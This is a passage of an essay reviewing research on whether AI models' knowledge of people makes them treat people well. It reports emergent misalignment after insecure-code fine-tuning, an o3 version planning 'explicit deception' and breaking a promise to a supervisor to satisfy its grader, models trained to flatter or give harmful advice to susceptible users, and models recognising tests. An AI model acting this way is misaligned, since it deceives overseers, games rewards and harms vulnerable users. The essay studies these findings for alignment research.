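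Dogs show that one species can shape another's feelings towards it. People have bred them for thousands of years, keeping the friendly ones and often killing those that bit. Many dogs are now devoted to their owners, although a dog knows very little about people. But breeders were always cleverer and more powerful than the dogs, and could usually see which ones were dangerous. There is no precedent for a less capable species training a more capable one.

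Training also rewards only what the trainers can check. An AI that cares about people and one that has merely worked out what its testers want to see could give the same answers for years. Christiano argues that even slight concern could save people, but an AI that passes these tests might have none. The better an AI understands people, the more easily it could pass without caring about them.

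## What do present AI systems show about knowing and caring?

Researchers can copy a language model, train only one copy further, and then give both the same exam and the same chances to treat people well or badly. If the two copies know nearly the same things but treat people very differently, something other than knowledge must explain the difference. Nobody can run this experiment on a person. Sophia Auld knew Frederick Douglass better by the time she turned on him, but she had also become used to owning a slave, and nobody could rerun her life with only one of those changes.

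The usual method is fine-tuning, in which developers train an already trained model further on a small set of examples. A few thousand examples add very little to the text the model has already learned from, but they can change its behaviour a great deal. Here, saying that a model "knows" something means only that it can answer questions about it or predict it correctly.

### Hostile models that kept their knowledge

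In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the dataset). The model then gave hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Most answers were still harmless. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of answers were hostile on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting answers, but 6% were on 48 questions chosen in advance.

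In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the training on four models and fine-tuned a copy of each on secure code. Another model then rated the models' answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better behaviour.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
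| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3 | 93 | 82 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5 | 89 | 84 | 54 |

Costa and Vicente tested whether the models had lost knowledge by asking them 228 exam questions from 57 subjects, ten times each. None of the four showed a statistically detectable loss. GPT-4o and Qwen3 scored about two points lower after training on insecure code, a drop that could be due to chance.

Domingues and colleagues found much the same with eight other models and thirteen sets of harmful or misleading examples. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, moved about 31% of the way from its original rate of bad behaviour to the worst possible rate, but lost only 1.7 points on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. Two of the eight models lost more than five points. One of them, Ministral-3-14B, also behaved worst, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. The effect on test scores also depends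 on the kind of data. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), examples of bad advice lowered models' exam scores, while examples of a malicious character hardly changed them.

Someone who thinks knowledge makes agents kind could object that exams in chemistry or law don't test understanding of people. Costa and Vicente have some evidence for this objection. They asked models to answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 characters. GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code, which may mean its picture of how people differ had become cruder. But fine-tuning on secure code also raised the figure, to 48%, without making GPT-4o behave worse. A cruder picture of people therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make a model hostile, though a larger loss might contribute.

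Another experiment checked whether models still knew the facts they had learned to contradict. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned a model on wrong answers to school mathematics problems that contained nothing harmful. The more wrong the training answers were, the more often the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, from 4% of the time after training on mild errors to over 60% after training on the worst. The fine-tuned model wrote wrong solutions, but in multiple-choice questions it still gave the correct answers a higher probability.

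They then taught the model one false fact at a time, using twelve recent news events. With one exception, the versions that still represented the true fact more strongly were more misaligned (r = 0.96 on one set of questions). This doesn't mean that retaining the truth caused the misalignment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the harm comes from training a model to assert what it doesn't believe, but twelve facts are too few to settle the matter.

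Researchers also disagree about why hostility spreads from code to other subjects. A popular explanation is that the model takes on a villain's character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Their reason is that they could predict which questions would bring out evil answers from how closely the model's representation of a question resembled its representation of the training examples. Neither explanation requires the model to have lost any knowledge about people.

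These experiments show that a model can keep nearly all its knowledge and still stop treating people decently. Its knowledge may have had an effect before then, since the model's good behaviour came from earlier training and the researchers trained some of that behaviour away. The experiments mostly measured models' written answers to questions, which are a rough guide to what the models would do.

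### Whose wishes does a model follow?

A model can also know what people want from it and do something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's o3 at four points during one run of reinforcement learning. The run was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training. An automatic grader scored the model's work to determine its rewards.

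A model that seeks its grader's approval and one that follows its developers' intentions will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of the model opposite beliefs by fine-tuning them on invented memos, news articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the model had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate.

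Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and found that it couldn't finish its programming task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In one transcript, which the researchers picked for illustration, the late version recalled that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a serious failure. It still planned to make the promise and break it, which it called "explicit deception", because it reasoned that it would probably be scored on whether the tests passed.

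The right-hand column is just as worrying, because someone who had tested only models that expected a reward for honesty would have seen broken promises fall from 24% to 9% and might have concluded that training was making the model more trustworthy.

The same thing happened when the model had to decide whether to falsify a report to regulators. Højmark and colleagues also taught the model harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over the training run, the model sided increasingly with the grader against users, the leadership and even European law. Its choices changed much less when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader. The researchers tested whether later versions had absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and found that neither explained the result. However, most of the tests involved programming, and the versions tested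 were not the o3 that OpenAI released, so a model with safety training might behave differently.

### Reading users in order to please them

Understanding individual users can make a model more harmful to some of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, to win approval from users simulated by a language model. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. When all users approved of being encouraged, the model soon learned to encourage them.

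The researchers then made only 2% of users respond this way, while the rest preferred sound advice. A short description of each user hinted at whether the person was independent or easily led. The model learned to encourage the susceptible 2% and kept giving the others appropriate advice. It gave opposite advice in two conversations that differed almost only in the user's character. The model used these hints about users to get approval, much as people in a competition used their thoughts about rivals to take more for themselves.

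When the model could write out its reasoning first, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Standard tests for flattery and abusive language detected little change in the model. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data hardly reduced the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data. But no real people took part, and the descriptions made susceptible users easier to spot than they would be in real life. The result still held when the descriptions did not call those users gullible.

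On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed, and that the model's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse.

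Whether a model singles people out seems to depend on whether it can tell what they want. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The forum's readers had blamed half of the posters.

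Before training, the model told about 34% of the blameworthy posters that they weren't in the wrong. This figure hardly changed if no users in training wanted validation, but it rose by three or four percentage points for every additional 10% of users who did. The model excused people more often even when they asked it to be honest. It still distinguished people who were at fault from people who weren't just as well as before, but it excused more people in both groups.

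When the researchers told the model during training what each user wanted, it excused at least 96% of those who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. This information changed whom the model flattered but didn't make its judgements fairer.

Training a model to sound caring doesn't solve this problem either. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025) found that warmer models' error rates were 7.6 percentage points higher on ordinary questions and 11 points higher when users had stated a belief about the answer.

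### Do personal details make a model more persuasive?

If models can exploit what they know about people, personal details should make them more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents personal details about them. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time. The odds of agreement were about 81% higher than with a human opponent, with a margin of error from 26% to 161%. Without the details, GPT-4's lead over humans was smaller and could be due to chance, according to their 2024 preprint. But a clear lead with the details and an unclear one without them doesn't establish that the details made the difference.

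A much larger study found that giving a model personal information about people made it only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about politics. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8 points out of 100. Adding personal information, including people's existing views and their reasons for them, increased this by 0.43 points on average, and none of the three ways of using it added more than one point.

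Telling the model to provide facts and evidence added 2.3 points, whereas facts without stories changed almost nothing in the doorstep conversations about immigrants. A language model can produce far more facts than a canvasser, in one case over 25 checkable claims per conversation, and a view about a policy may be easier to change than a feeling about a group of people. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

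In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised charity appeals raised more money than general ones in one study but not in another, and appeals tailored to the wrong person did worse than general ones.

A few personal details therefore seem to give present models little extra power to persuade. This doesn't contradict Williams and colleagues, whose model needed to recognise only the trait that determined whether bad advice would please the user. Months of conversation might also reveal much more than a person's age and political party. In these studies, the model used its information to win an argument or to raise money for charity, depending on the researchers' instructions.

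### Making a model represent others as itself

Some researchers have tried to build a link between understanding others and treating them well. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) trained models to represent themselves and others similarly, which is close to the shared circuit Sutskever has in mind. They ran a model on a sentence about itself and a matching sentence about someone else, measured how much its internal activity differed, and adjusted the model to shrink the difference.

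They then tested it with a story in which a burglar asks which room contains the most valuable object. A deceptive model sends him to the wrong room. After the training, deceptive answers fell from 74% to 17% in the smallest of three models, and from 100% in the other two to 9% and 3%. Fine-tuning all three models five times each took only about an hour.

This is some evidence that the way a model represents others affects how it treats them. But telling a burglar where to find a computer isn't an act of kindness. The training may also have worked by blurring the model's distinction between its own goals and the burglar's. To deceive someone, a model has to track that the person has less information than it does and has different goals. If it loses track of this, it will deceive less because it has become worse at representing other minds. Better evidence would come from a model that still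 passed tests like the hidden chocolate story and also gave something up to help someone.

Even then, the researchers would have produced the overlap by training for it. The experiment doesn't show that models develop such overlap, or become more honest, just by learning more about people.

### Teaching models the reasons

Developers have also begun to explain their principles to models instead of only rewarding good behaviour. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, around five values that include honesty and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company argued that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and said it was exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter.

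There is some reason to think this could help. In one experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained two copies of a model on each of 12 false facts. The first copy learned to assert the fact and never admit that it was false. The second learned it as part of a coherent account of a world in which it was true. For 11 of the 12 facts, the second copy became less misaligned than the first. Perhaps a model generalises better when what it learns to say fits into a coherent account. But the experiment tested false beliefs about news events rather than moral principles, so it is a poor basis for predicting the effect of good reasons.

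A model can also learn a reason as just another fact about its developers. The late version of o3 could recall how strongly the leadership objected to broken commitments, but it still broke its promise. It might have treated the leadership's reasons the same way. To find out what reasons contribute, a developer could train one copy on examples of good behaviour, another on the reasons for it, and a third on both. If the reasons alone made a model give something up for someone else, that would support the hope that knowledge leads to kindness better than anything in these experiments does.

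### Animals, and the trouble with comparing models

Animals make a useful test because developers have put less effort into how models talk about pigs than into how they talk about people. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) found that the human writing used to train models reflects people's tendency to deny that animals have minds.

*Speciesism in AI* (2025) tested models on 1,003 statements that treat animals as less important because of their species. The statements mention 44 kinds of animal and are mostly about meat, hunting, fur and leather. Many are mild, such as a remark that new buffalo-hide boots are very durable. Models had to say whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. They were good at recognising speciesism but rarely condemned it. Many people would give similar answers, so the models had probably learned both the concept and the usual attitude to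 it from human writing.

Even if more capable models show more regard for animals or people, their knowledge might not be the reason. The companies that build the most capable models also spend the most on training them to behave well, and both efforts have grown over the years. Any measure of good behaviour could therefore rise with ability even if ability contributed nothing, just as the nature reserve in the village made people who knew about bats seem kinder to them.

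More capable models may also be better at detecting when they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 recognised that a test set a grader's wishes against a user's, and submitted the code the user would prefer. A high score might then show only that the model can predict what its examiners want to see.

The persuasion experiments show how much this confound can matter. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model added 1.8 points of persuasion. They found no reliable link with size among models that companies had trained in their own ways. Two versions of GPT-4o, which presumably differed only in their later training, were 3.5 points apart, more than the researchers would expect to gain from a hundred times as much computing power.

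Studies of emergent misalignment differ on whether larger models become more misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein found that they did after training on insecure code (r = 0.67 across 13 models), and that only models with more than 200 billion parameters, or adjustable values, became misaligned consistently. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation, perhaps partly because their largest model had only 70 billion parameters. The two newest models in their study changed least, one of them hardly at all. Better safety training could explain this, but Domingues and colleagues suggest that the model that hardly changed may have been less affected because their fine-tuning method left part of its unusual design untouched. Neither study gives evidence that larger models are harder to turn against people.

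### What a clean experiment would vary

A better experiment would vary knowledge and training separately. Researchers could make four copies of one model, then train two only to finish tasks and the other two to avoid causing suffering as well. One copy from each pair would then read documents showing that an invented animal feels pain, while the other would read equally long documents about the animal's diet. Each copy would then get a task that it could finish only by hurting the animals. The invented figures below show how often each copy might spare them in 100 attempts.

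| What is really going on | Trained only to finish tasks: told about diet, told about pain | Also trained to avoid suffering: told about diet, told about pain |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge produces concern | 10 and 50 | 20 and 80 |
| Knowledge guides concern that training supplied | 10 and 10 | 20 and 80 |
| Training makes the model gentle whatever it knows | 10 and 10 | 80 and 80 |

If researchers tested only models with the extra training, such as released products, they couldn't tell the first two rows apart. They would also need to repeat the experiment on models of several sizes with the same training, to see whether a more capable model responds more to the same fact. They would need to vary what the models believe about their grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, in case a model spares the animals only because it expects a reward for it.

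All four copies would still start from a model trained on human writing, and people who write about pain usually make clear that it is bad. A copy trained only to finish tasks might therefore spare the animals because it had learned that attitude along with the facts. To rule this out, researchers would have to train a model on text that describes suffering accurately but never presents it as a reason to act, and very little such text exists.
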